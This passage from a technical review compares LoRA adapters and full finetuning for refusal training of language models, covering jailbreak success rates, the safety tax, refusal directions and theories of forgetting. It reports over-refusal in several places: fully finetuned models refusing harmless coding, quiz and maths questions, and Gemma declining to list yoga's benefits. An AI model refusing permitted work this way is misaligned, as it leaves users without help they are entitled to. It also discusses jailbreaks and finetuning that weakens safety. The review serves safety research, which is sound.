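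Two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, made from the same chat model, each lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 6.3% in one model and from 29.5% to 1.2% in the other.

DirectRefusal may explain much of this because it has no examples in which the model thinks through a problem and answers it. The easiest way to fit such data is to skip the thinking and refuse, and the model may then do the same on a maths problem. Huang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so we can't tell from their scores how often this happened. They also didn't try adapters.

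### Rank-1 adapters on reasoning models

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained adapters on the same refusals. They used three models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1: two built on Qwen, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and one on Llama, with 8 billion. Full finetuning ran for 5 epochs, and LoRA ran for 10 with rank-1 adapters on the MLP layers only.

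They saved and tested a copy of each model after every epoch. For safety, they asked each model the StrongREJECT questions and had LlamaGuard-3 label each response safe or unsafe. For capability, they used AIME, GPQA, HumanEval and MBPP (another set of short Python problems), sampling eight answers to every question.

Full finetuning made the models much safer but considerably worse at reasoning. The models trained with adapters reached comparable safety, and their reasoning scores mostly stayed near the originals. The 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at coding and the Llama model got slightly worse on AIME, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly across the tests. The pattern was the same on BeaverTails as on StrongREJECT.

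Xue and Mirzasoleiman plot every saved checkpoint, which is better evidence than a comparison of two finished models because readers can look for a fully finetuned checkpoint that is as safe as an adapter checkpoint and compare their reasoning. The adapters also trained for twice as many epochs, so shorter training doesn't explain why they kept their reasoning ability.

The main weakness of this comparison is that both methods used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, which Huang and colleagues had used for full finetuning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full finetuning, so a shared rate probably suits one method better than the other. The adapters learned to refuse, which suggests that the rate was high enough for them and perhaps too high for full finetuning. This may matter because full finetuning forgot less at lower rates in Liu, Wang and Zhang's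 results on maths. Nobody knows how much of the safety tax on these models would remain at a tenth of the learning rate.

Part of full finetuning's loss on coding is over-refusal. The standard test software starts each response with a sentence introducing a Python script, and the model continues from there. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence because it made reasoning models skip their thinking. They note that the fully finetuned models often refuse coding questions without it, and that including it in effect forces them to write code. Removing it was reasonable, since real users don't begin the model's answer for it.

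Nor did they test jailbreaks, which they considered a job for other defences. Their result therefore concerns plainly worded harmful requests.

### Adapters on ordinary chat models

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, did test jailbreaks, and they used instruction-tuned models (chat models without extra reasoning training). They trained on about 4,000 harmful requests in 15 kinds of disguise, each with a safe response written by GPT-4. They ran three epochs, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for full finetuning and 10⁻⁵ for LoRA, the tenfold ratio that Thinking Machines recommends.

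The results below are for SFT on these refusals alone. Attack success is on WildJailbreak, and LlamaGuard-2 judged the responses.

| Model | Attack success | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05% | 7.65 | 70.43% | 71.2% | 80.94% |
| Full finetuning | 0.05% | 6.64 | 67.22% | 60.4% | 79.69% |
| LoRA | 7.80% | 7.64 | 69.47% | 70.2% | 81.16% |
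| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30% | 7.43 | 54.48% | 45.8% | 68.63% |
| Full finetuning | 0.05% | 6.06 | 9.34% | 32.6% | 66.28% |
| LoRA | 0.45% | 7.31 | 53.49% | 45.6% | 68.40% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 56.70% | 6.55 | 56.81% | 10.0% | 40.24% |
| Full finetuning | 0.00% | 3.08 | 6.25% | 0.4% | 38.96% |
| LoRA | 7.15% | 6.20 | 53.36% | 12.6% | 40.21% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, full finetuning lowered the MATH-500 score by 10.8 points and LoRA lowered it by 1.0. Sampling error on 500 problems is about 2 points, so chance could explain LoRA's drop but not full finetuning's. On Llama, LoRA lost at most a point on each of MMLU, MATH-500 and HumanEval.

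LoRA did less well on Mistral, where the adapter model lost 5% of its MT-Bench score and 6% of its MMLU score. Its MATH-500 score rose, but the original model had solved only 50 of the 500 problems, so the test is not very informative for this model. Adapters may disrupt Mistral more than other models. Xie and Alanwar found the same when they compared base models, with Mistral-7B by far the most prone to intruder dimensions. Full finetuning still did far worse than LoRA on Mistral, producing a model that solved 2 of the 500 problems.

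Results were similar with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Full finetuning reduced its MATH-500 score from 74.8% to 59.4% and attack success from 29.55% to 0.10%, while LoRA reduced them to 71.0% and 6.10%.

### Preference training instead of imitation

Mou and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO). Each DPO example has a request x, a preferred response y⁺ (here the refusal) and a rejected one y⁻ (the harmful answer). The loss is

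ℓ = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

where p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy of the original, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Take β = 0.1. Before training, p and p₀ are the same, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 10 and lowers that of the harmful answer by 10, the bracket is 20 and the loss is 0.13. From there the model gains little by going further. SFT, by contrast, keeps pushing until the model reproduces the exact wording of the refusal.

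They ran full finetuning with both SFT and DPO, each once on refusals only and once with 12,000 ordinary examples added. They trained adapters on refusals only. The table gives all six results for Qwen2.5-7B and adds a second jailbreak test, SG-Bench.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | SG-Bench attacks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, full, refusals only | 0.05% | 0.08% | 67.22% | 60.4% |
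| SFT, full, mixture | 16.25% | 2.26% | 68.84% | 61.4% |
| SFT, LoRA, refusals only | 7.80% | 0.85% | 69.47% | 70.2% |
| DPO, full, refusals only | 15.95% | 1.40% | 69.98% | 66.4% |
| DPO, full, mixture | 29.95% | 10.46% | 70.50% | 69.2% |
| DPO, LoRA, refusals only | 29.40% | 15.11% | 70.20% | 71.6% |

DPO preserved this model's capabilities better than SFT but left it easier to attack. With full finetuning on refusals only, the MATH-500 score fell 4.8 points under DPO and 10.8 under SFT, and WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded about 16% of the time after DPO. Some of the difference may come from the amount of training, since Mou and colleagues ran DPO for one epoch and SFT for three.

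DPO does not always preserve capabilities. Full finetuning of Mistral with DPO on refusals alone produced the worst model in the study. Its MT-Bench score fell from 6.55 to 2.04, and the share of HumanEval problems it solved fell from 40% to 22%.

LoRA with DPO preserved almost all general capabilities but changed behaviour the least. With it, attack success on Qwen2.5-7B was still 29%, so these runs suggest that a developer who wants strong refusal from an adapter would do better with SFT.

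### Comparing models that are equally safe

In the Qwen comparison that looks best for LoRA, the adapter model kept 10 more points on MATH-500 than the fully finetuned model, but it also fulfilled 7.80% of the attacks instead of 0.05%. This makes the comparison unfair to full finetuning, which might have preserved some of those 10 points if it had been stopped early, when the model still fulfilled 7.80% of the attacks.

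Other pairs in the data of Mou and colleagues avoid this problem. One of them, SFT on Llama, is the study's strongest single result for adapters. With the same training data, full finetuning and LoRA ended at 0.05% and 0.45% on WildJailbreak, and both were below 0.3% on the two other jailbreak tests. But full finetuning lowered the MATH-500 score by 13 points and the MT-Bench score by more than one point, while LoRA lowered them by 0.2 and 0.12 points.

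LoRA also compares well with full finetuning on the mixture, which is the approach most developers would use. For Qwen2.5-7B with SFT, the adapter model was safer on all three jailbreak tests and more capable on all four capability tests. Because it was also safer, its higher capability can't be explained by the adapter having learned less. On Llama and Mistral, the adapter model was again safer, but the fully finetuned model scored higher on MMLU, by 10 points for Llama and 2 for Mistral.

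LoRA's advantage nearly disappears with DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, where neither method was clearly better. LoRA and full finetuning on the mixture had almost equal WildJailbreak scores (29.40% and 29.95%). LoRA was ahead by 2.4 points (12 problems) on MATH-500, but behind by 0.3 points on MMLU and 1.0 on HumanEval, and it was easier to attack on SG-Bench.

These last two comparisons change both the data and the method. The study doesn't include an adapter trained on the mixture, which would show whether ordinary examples also help LoRA or just weaken its refusals.

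### Lost knowledge or refused questions?

Loss of knowledge alone can't explain Llama's MMLU score of 9.34% after full finetuning. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had forgotten everything and picked letters at random would score about 25%. The lower score means that Llama mostly failed to pick a letter at all.

Mou and colleagues count an MMLU response as correct only if it starts with the right option. A refusal scores zero, and so would "The answer is B" when B is right, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost capabilities. They also read some of the responses and found that the models trained only on refusals often refused harmless instructions.

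Llama's other scores also suggest that its MMLU changes reflect answer format more than knowledge. After full finetuning with DPO on refusals only, it scored 11.83% on MMLU but still solved 45.8% of MATH-500, the same as before, and 67.4% of HumanEval, down from 68.6%. A model that had lost most of its knowledge would probably not do so well on either. After full finetuning with SFT on the mixture, Llama scored 63.41% on MMLU, 9 points above the original. It is unlikely to have learned enough about subjects like law and anatomy from 12,000 general examples to explain that gain. More probably, it learned to answer in the format that the scoring requires.

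The losses on MATH-500 are harder to interpret, because a refusal, a badly formatted answer and a wrong one all score zero there too. A tester could separate them by reporting accuracy on attempted problems. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 500 problems and solves 300 of the remaining 400. Its reported score is 60%, but it solved 75% of what it attempted. If it used to solve 75% of all 500, then its mathematics is probably unharmed. (This isn't certain, since the model might refuse mostly the hard problems.)

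Developers should care whether a model is refusing needlessly or has lost a skill, even if a user whose question goes unanswered won't. Adding permitted requests with answers to the training set can correct needless refusals, but it may not restore a skill that the training has damaged. The MMLU results are therefore better evidence of whether LoRA limits over-refusal, which needs its own tests, than of whether it protects knowledge.

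### Experiments from 2026

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model in *Safety Tax*, on DirectRefusal with full finetuning and with QLoRA. They then repeated the training on a version of DirectRefusal in which s1.1-7B had restated each thought and refusal in its own words. In the results below, reasoning is the average score on four tests, and safety is the average share of safe responses on three.

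| Training | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Full finetuning, original refusals | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| QLoRA, original refusals | 58.0% | 38.3% |
| Full finetuning, restated refusals | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| QLoRA, restated refusals | 59.2% | 98.7% |

On the original refusals, the adapter preserved reasoning perfectly because it learned nothing. There may have been a mistake in running or reporting this one test, though. Five of the eight individual scores match the untrained model's to the first decimal place, including the score on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and the same settings worked very well on the restated refusals.

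With the restated refusals, the adapter model was safer on average than the fully finetuned model and scored about 10 points higher on reasoning. It was slightly less safe on BeaverTails, where it gave harmful answers to 4.7% of the questions, compared with 1.9% after full finetuning. This result favors LoRA and does not depend on the adapter having learned less.

Xie and colleagues still used different learning rates for the two methods, 5 × 10⁻⁵ for full finetuning and 10⁻⁵ for QLoRA. Their full finetuning rate was fifty times the one Mou and colleagues used for models of about the same size, and it came with much greater damage. Their model's MATH-500 score fell from 81.4% to 10.2%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 71.2% to 60.4% in Mou and colleagues' study. The models and data also differed, so this comparison doesn't prove that the higher rate caused the extra damage. But Mou and colleagues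 report that full finetuning tended to cause catastrophic forgetting when the learning rate was too high, and the three studies with the clearest safety tax all used the higher rate.

The choice of learning rate can easily decide a comparison between LoRA and full finetuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) tested both methods on a related task, classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 random seeds per method. Full finetuning was about 2 points more accurate at the first set of learning rates. With a rate selected separately for each method, LoRA scored 84.45% and full finetuning 84.07%, which were equivalent under the paper's statistical test. The experiment measured accuracy on the new task, not retention of old skills, but some reported gaps between LoRA and full finetuning on refusal are no larger than 2 points.

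In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained seven reasoning models on DirectRefusal as a baseline for their own method. They probably used adapters for these runs, since they report using rank-32 adapters on the query and value matrices in every configuration and list the lack of full finetuning as a limitation. But they also say that baselines kept their original training settings, and the original DirectRefusal experiment used full finetuning. The table orders the models by how much harmful answers fell on StrongREJECT.

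| Model | Harmful answers, before and after | Reasoning average, before and after | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.5% → 11.8% | 45.0% → 40.6% | −4.3 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 54.0% → 0.6% | 67.7% → 62.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1% → 5.8% | 64.9% → 64.0% | −0.9 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 63.6% → 33.6% | 69.2% → 67.6% | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.3% → 3.2% | 74.5% → 74.3% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 1.9% | 76.1% → 78.0% | +1.9 |
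| R1-Distill 1.5B | 82.1% → 82.8% | 53.8% → 52.9% | −0.9 |

The two models whose behaviour changed most also lost the most reasoning, and the models that barely changed lost little or nothing. If these runs trained adapters, the adapters did not eliminate the safety tax, and some models that seemed to retain their capabilities well had learned little. The R1-Distill 8B row is the most informative, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the same model on the same data and found only a slight drop, on AIME, whereas here AIME accuracy fell from 47.5% to 40.0%. If the runs were full finetuning, the safety tax was far smaller than in the other studies, which would again suggest that training settings matter a lot.

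*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists DirectRefusal scores for four of these models. These match Lee and colleagues' scores exactly, so they should not count as a second replication.

### The small model that did not benefit

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA had no useful advantage on one model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model without reasoning training. They measured its safety with StrongREJECT and its usefulness with three language tests: COPA (picking the likelier cause or effect of an event), MultiRC (answering questions about a paragraph), and CB (judging whether a passage supports a claim). Unlike with the reasoning models, no LoRA-finetuned version of this model combined good safety with good scores on these tests.

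They argue that a small update disturbs simple instruction following more easily than reasoning because instruction following is a less complex skill. This argument rests on a mathematical model of forgetting that needs to be discussed separately. But as a rule about chat models, it doesn't fit the results of Mou and colleagues, who also used chat models without reasoning training and whose adapters kept MT-Bench scores within 0.35 points of the original on all four models.

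The two studies differ in several other ways, most obviously in model size. The smallest model that Mou and colleagues tested has 7 billion parameters. The results in *ThinkSafe* only weakly support size as the explanation. Among the Qwen3 models, the smallest lost the most reasoning ability, but it also had the most to learn about safety, and the R1-Distill 8B model lost about as much for a similar gain in safety.

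The adapters also differed in rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used rank 1 unless they said otherwise, and Mou and colleagues generally used rank 8. Rank 1 was enough for the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, so the lower rank is unlikely to explain the difference in results, though nobody has shown that rank 1 is enough for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The training data is a more likely explanation. Xue and Mirzasoleiman usually train on DirectRefusal, which consists of plainly worded harmful requests, while Mou and colleagues used requests wrapped in long jailbreak prompts. A short quiz question looks more like a plain request than a jailbreak, so a model trained on plain requests may be more likely to refuse it.

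The tests could matter just as much. COPA's standard validation set has 100 questions and CB's has fewer than 60, so one changed answer moves the score by one or two points. None of the three tests covers maths, code or open conversation. Training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on the jailbreak data and scoring it on MT-Bench and MATH-500, as well as the three language tests, would show whether its size was the problem.

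## Why might a low-rank update be enough to teach refusal?

Refusal may be unusually simple to change. In the chat models researchers have examined, it depends largely on one or a few directions in the internal activations, so a small change to the weights could be enough to strengthen it. Two explanations for the success of adapters build on this. Xue and Mirzasoleiman use a mathematical model in which a low-rank update is too limited to erase old skills. Mou and colleagues argue that adapters respond to input patterns that matter little to the original weights. Both ideas are plausible but unproven. The mathematical model leaves out much of how language models work, and randomly chosen directions would score about as low as adapters do on Mou and colleagues' main measurement.

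### Refusal directions

For each token, each layer of a language model passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 4,096 numbers, so it marks a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction on which refusal largely depended. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Interfering with the direction affected refusal far more than other abilities, and scores on MMLU and GSM-8K mostly stayed close to the originals. However,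 accuracy consistently fell on TruthfulQA, a test that includes questions about stereotypes and conspiracy theories.

Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof. They do not know what the direction represents, and suggest it could be harm or danger instead of refusal itself.

Later researchers found more than one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for sets of perpendicular directions where each direction, and any positive mixture of them, controls refusal. They found sets of up to five directions in every model family. Larger Qwen models seemed to support bigger sets than smaller ones.

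Joad and colleagues compared the directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, from declining to help with a crime to pointing out that a request is incomplete. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for two different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of the 11 had a similar effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the reply, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

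One direction can therefore control how readily a model refuses, but an adapter also has to learn when refusal is appropriate. The model may already contain much of that knowledge. *Minionese* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They showed that a jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. Refusal training for such a model would only have to strengthen the link from harmfulness to refusal, which is a much smaller change than teaching the model what harm is. If so, small updates should work better for familiar harms than for an unusual policy such as the civics tutor's.

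### From activations to weights

A rank-1 adapter could strengthen that link. Its row A would respond to the harmfulness pattern, and its column B would add the refusal direction to the layer's output. But training may not find such an update even though a refusal direction exists, and one such update may not be enough.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, compared activations and weights directly in Llama-3.2-3B. Some of the adapters were trained to make the model prefer harmful answers, and others to make it prefer unhelpful ones. A simple classifier on the model's activations separated the two objectives perfectly, as did an analysis of the weights. But the classifier's direction and the main directions of the weight updates had a cosine of at most about 0.098.

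This is only weak evidence that the two kinds of direction are unrelated. Paul's adapters changed the query and value matrices, whose outputs are not the activations that the classifier used, so there was little reason to expect the directions to match. Paul got a more informative result by building adapters directly from activation directions, without training. The models could not write coherent text with these adapters at any strength tested, so converting an activation direction into a useful weight update is evidently not straightforward.

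A rank-1 adapter changes more than one direction in the model. The 14-billion-parameter model that Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained has 48 layers with three MLP matrices each, so a rank-1 adapter on all of them makes 144 separate changes, one per matrix.

Full finetuning spreads its changes much more widely. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this with the stable rank, which for a matrix M is

stable rank(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

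where σ₁ is the strength of the matrix's strongest direction, σ₂ that of the next, and so on. A matrix whose directions have strengths of 10, 5 and 5 has an ordinary rank of 3 but a stable rank of (100 + 25 + 25) / 100 = 1.5, because one direction dominates. When they fully finetuned the 14-billion-parameter model on refusals, the update had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. The stable rank of a rank-1 adapter is always 1. They conjecture that the extra directions in the full update serve no purpose for refusal and damage the model's reasoning.

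A stable rank of 40 to 100 is high only compared with an adapter's. The model's activations have 5,120 dimensions, and a square matrix of that width filled with random numbers would have a stable rank of about 1,280. Stable rank also doesn't show which directions refusal needed. To find out, researchers could keep only the few strongest directions of the full update, then test whether the model still refuses and whether its reasoning recovers.

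### A linear model of forgetting

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain when a low-rank update should preserve old skills by analysing a much simpler model than a language model, a single matrix W that turns an input into a prediction. W starts out perfect at a base task, which represents reasoning. They then train it on a second task, which represents refusal.

Each task has a correct matrix Θ. Inputs for the task have a strong signal in some directions, with scale s, and weak noise in all the others, with scale n. Only the signal affects the right answer. The average squared error on the task then works out as

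L(W) = s² × ‖W − Θ‖² (in the signal directions) + n² × ‖W‖² (in the noise directions)

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first part penalises wrong answers to the signal. The second part penalises any response to the noise. Xue and Mirzasoleiman scale the tasks so that a matrix of zeros, which knows nothing about either task, has a loss of C on both.

The two main assumptions are that the signal directions of the two tasks are perpendicular and that each task's noise, though never zero, is much weaker than the other task's signal. One of the three theorems also limits the strength of the base matrix. The ratio of its strongest direction to the refusal matrix's weakest direction must be smaller than the refusal task's signal-to-noise ratio.

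The theorems also use a task's intrinsic dimension, which is the stable rank of its correct matrix, and the overshoot, Δ. The overshoot is the adapter's rank r minus the rank that the refusal task requires, or zero if r is smaller than that.

**Full finetuning forgets.** After full finetuning has run to completion,

refusal loss = 0 and base loss ≥ C

so the model does at least as badly on the base task as a matrix of zeros. It may seem odd that training on one task should destroy a perpendicular one. The reason is the noise. In the refusal data, the base task's signal directions contain only noise, and the base weights turn that noise into small errors. Training removes the errors by removing the weights.

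**LoRA can learn only a simple task.** For an adapter of rank r,

refusal loss ≥ C × (1 − r / intrinsic dimension of refusal)

with a minimum of zero. If refusal had an intrinsic dimension of 80, a rank-8 adapter would be left with a loss of at least 0.9C and would have learned almost nothing.

**LoRA preserves a complex task.** If r is large enough for the refusal task, the refusal loss is close to zero and

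base loss ≤ C × Δ / intrinsic dimension of the base task

plus a small term that depends on the noise. The proof works by tracking how the adapter uses its rank. It first learns the refusal matrix, because that reduces the loss the most. It then uses each spare direction to cancel the strongest remaining direction of the base matrix, for the same reason that full finetuning erases all of them. The damage is therefore the share of the base matrix's total squared strength that lies in its Δ strongest directions. If the base task spreads its strength over many directions, losing a few of them does little harm.

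Suppose refusal needs rank 1 and the developer chooses rank 8, an overshoot of 7. The table gives the bound for the three intrinsic dimensions that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used in simulations.

| Intrinsic dimension of the base task | Upper bound on the base loss |
|---|---|
| 118.5 | 7 / 118.5 × C ≈ 0.06C |
| 15.5 | 7 / 15.5 × C ≈ 0.45C |
| 1.2 | 7 / 1.2 × C ≈ 5.8C |

The last bound is not useful because completely forgetting the base task raises its loss by only about C. In the simulations, the refusal task had an intrinsic dimension of 1.2. When the base task also had a dimension of 1.2, no rank brought the losses on both tasks down to 0.05 or less. A narrow range of ranks did so when the base task's dimension was 15.5, and a wide range did when it was 118.5.

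Xue and Mirzasoleiman conclude that LoRA should work best when the new task is simple and the old one is complex. They argue that refusal and reasoning fit this description, citing the refusal directions as evidence that refusal is simple.

### Does the linear model describe real training?

The three intrinsic dimensions are settings in a simulation, not measurements of a language model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman infer from the complexity of reasoning that it has a high intrinsic dimension. That inference is reasonable, but a developer can't use it to determine whether the bound for a real model is 0.06C or 0.45C.

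The result on full finetuning also depends on training long enough to erase the base weights. With invented values of s = 1 and n = 0.1 for both tasks and a learning rate of 0.1, each step of full finetuning removes 20% of the remaining error in the refusal matrix, but only 0.2% of the base matrix. After 20 steps, the model has learned 98.8% of the refusal matrix and kept 96% of the base matrix. After 2,000 steps, it has kept only 2% of the base matrix. So in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's linear model, full finetuning that stops at the right time does nearly as well as a perfectly sized adapter. Their theorem compares LoRA with full finetuning that never stops, whereas refusal training usually lasts a few epochs.

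The assumption that the tasks are perpendicular is harder to defend. A request for a burglary plan and a maths problem may both be written in English and use the same chat format, so their activations must share many features. If the signal directions of the two tasks overlap, learning to refuse can change the model's answers to maths problems even when the adapter's rank is exactly right.

Results from trained adapters give the theory mixed support. It predicts that raising the rank above what refusal requires will increase forgetting, but Mou and colleagues found that rank had only a slight effect and that general ability fell more at very small ranks. LoRA's poor results on the small Qwen2-1.5B chat model fit the theory if instruction following has a low intrinsic dimension, but the success of adapters on larger chat models counts against that explanation.

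### Updates that avoid the original directions

Mou and colleagues use singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix into directions. Each direction has an input pattern that the matrix responds to, an output pattern that it produces in response, and a strength. They then compare the input patterns of the original matrix W₀ with those of the update ΔW.

Suppose the two sets of patterns are perpendicular. Any input x then splits into a part x₀ that only the original matrix responds to and a part x_Δ that only the update responds to, and the finetuned layer computes

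(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x₀ + ΔWx_Δ

so neither matrix interferes with the other. For example, suppose a layer has three inputs, the original matrix responds to the first two, and the adapter responds to the third. A maths question with activations (2, 1, 0) gets the same output as before. A harmful request with activations (2, 1, 5) gets that output plus the adapter's contribution.

To test this on real models, Mou and colleagues took the eight strongest input patterns of each original matrix and the eight strongest of its update. They computed all 64 cosines between the two sets and recorded the largest. They then compared training methods using the five matrices with the highest values. These values were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full finetuning.

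Two other measurements, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also support this explanation. LoRA changed the weights more than full finetuning did in most layers, but it changed the activations less on ordinary requests and more on jailbreaks. The size of a weight change is evidently a poor guide to the damage it does. In full finetuning, too, adding ordinary examples to the refusals made the weight changes much larger, even though it generally preserved more of the models' abilities.

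The activation result is close to what a successful safety adapter should produce, but it doesn't establish the cause. The fully finetuned models often refused harmless requests, and a model about to refuse will have different activations from one about to answer, regardless of the angle between its weight patterns.

Adapters for Llama-3.1-8B trained on 4,000 examples of finance or code lowered general performance more than the safety adapter did, and their input patterns were more similar to those of the original weights. This suggests that refusal may be easier to add separately than knowledge of a subject, although the evidence comes from only three adapters on one model.

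### How much similarity would chance produce?

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give the general rule that a random update in n dimensions has only about d/n of its squared length in any fixed set of d directions. For eight directions out of 4,096, that share is about 0.2%.

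The same reasoning gives a random baseline for the adapters. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/64, or 0.016. The largest of 64 such cosines would be about 0.04, and the largest across the roughly 200 matrices of an 8-billion-parameter model would be about 0.06. Mou and colleagues do not report a random baseline, but their adapter values of less than 0.1 are close to the one calculated here. A low value therefore doesn't show that training steered the adapter away from the model's existing skills.

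LoRA's initialization could also keep the similarity values low. An adapter's input patterns all come from the matrix A, which starts out random. If training moves A only a little, these patterns remain nearly random and so nearly perpendicular to any small set of directions. Initialization can't fully explain the low values, because the finance and code adapters presumably also started out random and ended up more similar to the original weights. Still, a fair test should include the similarity before training.

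Full finetuning produced cosines above 0.4, far beyond chance, so it does change the model along some of its strongest directions. But an update that is unlike the original directions can still be harmful, as the intruder dimensions in Shuttleworth and colleagues' maths adapter showed.

The measurement also doesn't fully match the theory. The derivation requires the update to be perpendicular to every pattern the original matrix responds to. This is usually impossible, because a trained matrix usually responds at least weakly to inputs in every direction. Mou and colleagues compared only the eight strongest patterns, and they found that the result depends on this choice. When they compared more directions than the adapter's rank, the similarity rose sharply because the adapter did not use the extra directions.

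Even perfect separation within one layer might not last, because later layers combine their inputs nonlinearly. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this in Gemma 2 2B, where suppressing one of two exactly perpendicular refusal directions in the activations also weakened the other in later layers.

If overlap with the original weights causes forgetting, reducing the overlap should help. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on their 14-billion-parameter model. They first compared rank-4 adapters with full finetuning on four measures of overlap and found that the adapters overlapped less in most types of matrix, though sometimes only slightly. They then added a penalty on overlap to the training loss and tried several strengths, but the results did not change significantly.

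Editing the adapter after training worked a little better. The edit removed the parts of the update that lay in the 64 strongest input and output directions of the original matrix. This lowered safety, so the edit also multiplied what remained by up to 1.25 to compensate. The edited adapters balanced safety and reasoning better on AIME and GPQA, slightly better on MBPP+ (a stricter version of the MBPP coding test), and slightly worse on the stricter version of HumanEval. The original adapters had already kept most of the model's reasoning, which left little room for improvement. Still, overlap looks like at most a modest cause of the forgetting that remained.

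### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Some defences against harmful finetuning assume that a model's safety behaviour occupies its own subspace, a small set of directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025) looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their candidates were the strongest directions of the update that had turned each base model (the model before chat training) into a chat model. They also included the strongest directions from their own training of the base models on safe responses.

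They then trained the models further, on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay inside the candidate subspace. Compared with an equally large part of the update from random directions, this part improved maths more after the maths training and increased harmfulness more after the harmful training. A subspace specific to safety should have mattered more for the harmful training. These seem instead to be directions in which any change has a large effect.

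Removing the candidate subspace was no more selective. Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update inside the subspace. The models became less harmful but also worse at maths.

They also compared the main directions of different updates, scoring their overlap from 0 to 1. Two random subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, and every pair of updates overlapped more than that. In the models they had trained on safe responses, the safety update overlapped most with the maths update and much less with the harmful update.

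This overlap casts doubt on the idea that safety training works in directions of its own, but it does not directly contradict Mou and colleagues, who compared a safety update with the original weights, not with another update. The training data may also explain some of the overlap. A base model trained on questions with safe responses learns both to be safe and to answer questions, and it would need the second skill for maths problems too. The chat models in Mou and colleagues' study could already answer questions, so their adapters had less to learn.

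Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate region for harmful prompts in the activations either. Harmful and harmless prompts produced activations with largely the same main directions, and the activations from two sets of harmful prompts were not always more similar to each other than to those from maths prompts. These results are compatible with a refusal direction, because two groups of activations can spread out along the same main axes and still differ consistently along a minor one, which a comparison of the main axes could easily miss.

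A different objection, from Springer and colleagues, is that an update may start out perpendicular to the directions a skill depends on and then drift into them. They study the reverse problem, in which harmless finetuning weakens a model's safety. The curvature of the new task's loss can gradually bend training towards the sensitive directions. Under their assumptions, the drift grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage at least as fast as the fourth power. At that minimum rate, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16 in the early stages.

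The theorem applies to skills that depend on a few very sensitive directions. Refusal may be such a skill, but mathematics is less obviously one, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman assume the opposite about reasoning. Mou and colleagues also measured similarity at the end of training, when any such drift should already have affected the result. Even for refusal, researchers disagree about the shape of the loss. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that safety training makes a model's safety behaviour less sensitive to small weight changes. Harmless finetuning then concentrates the sensitivity in the late MLP layers and disrupts the step from recognising harm to refusing.

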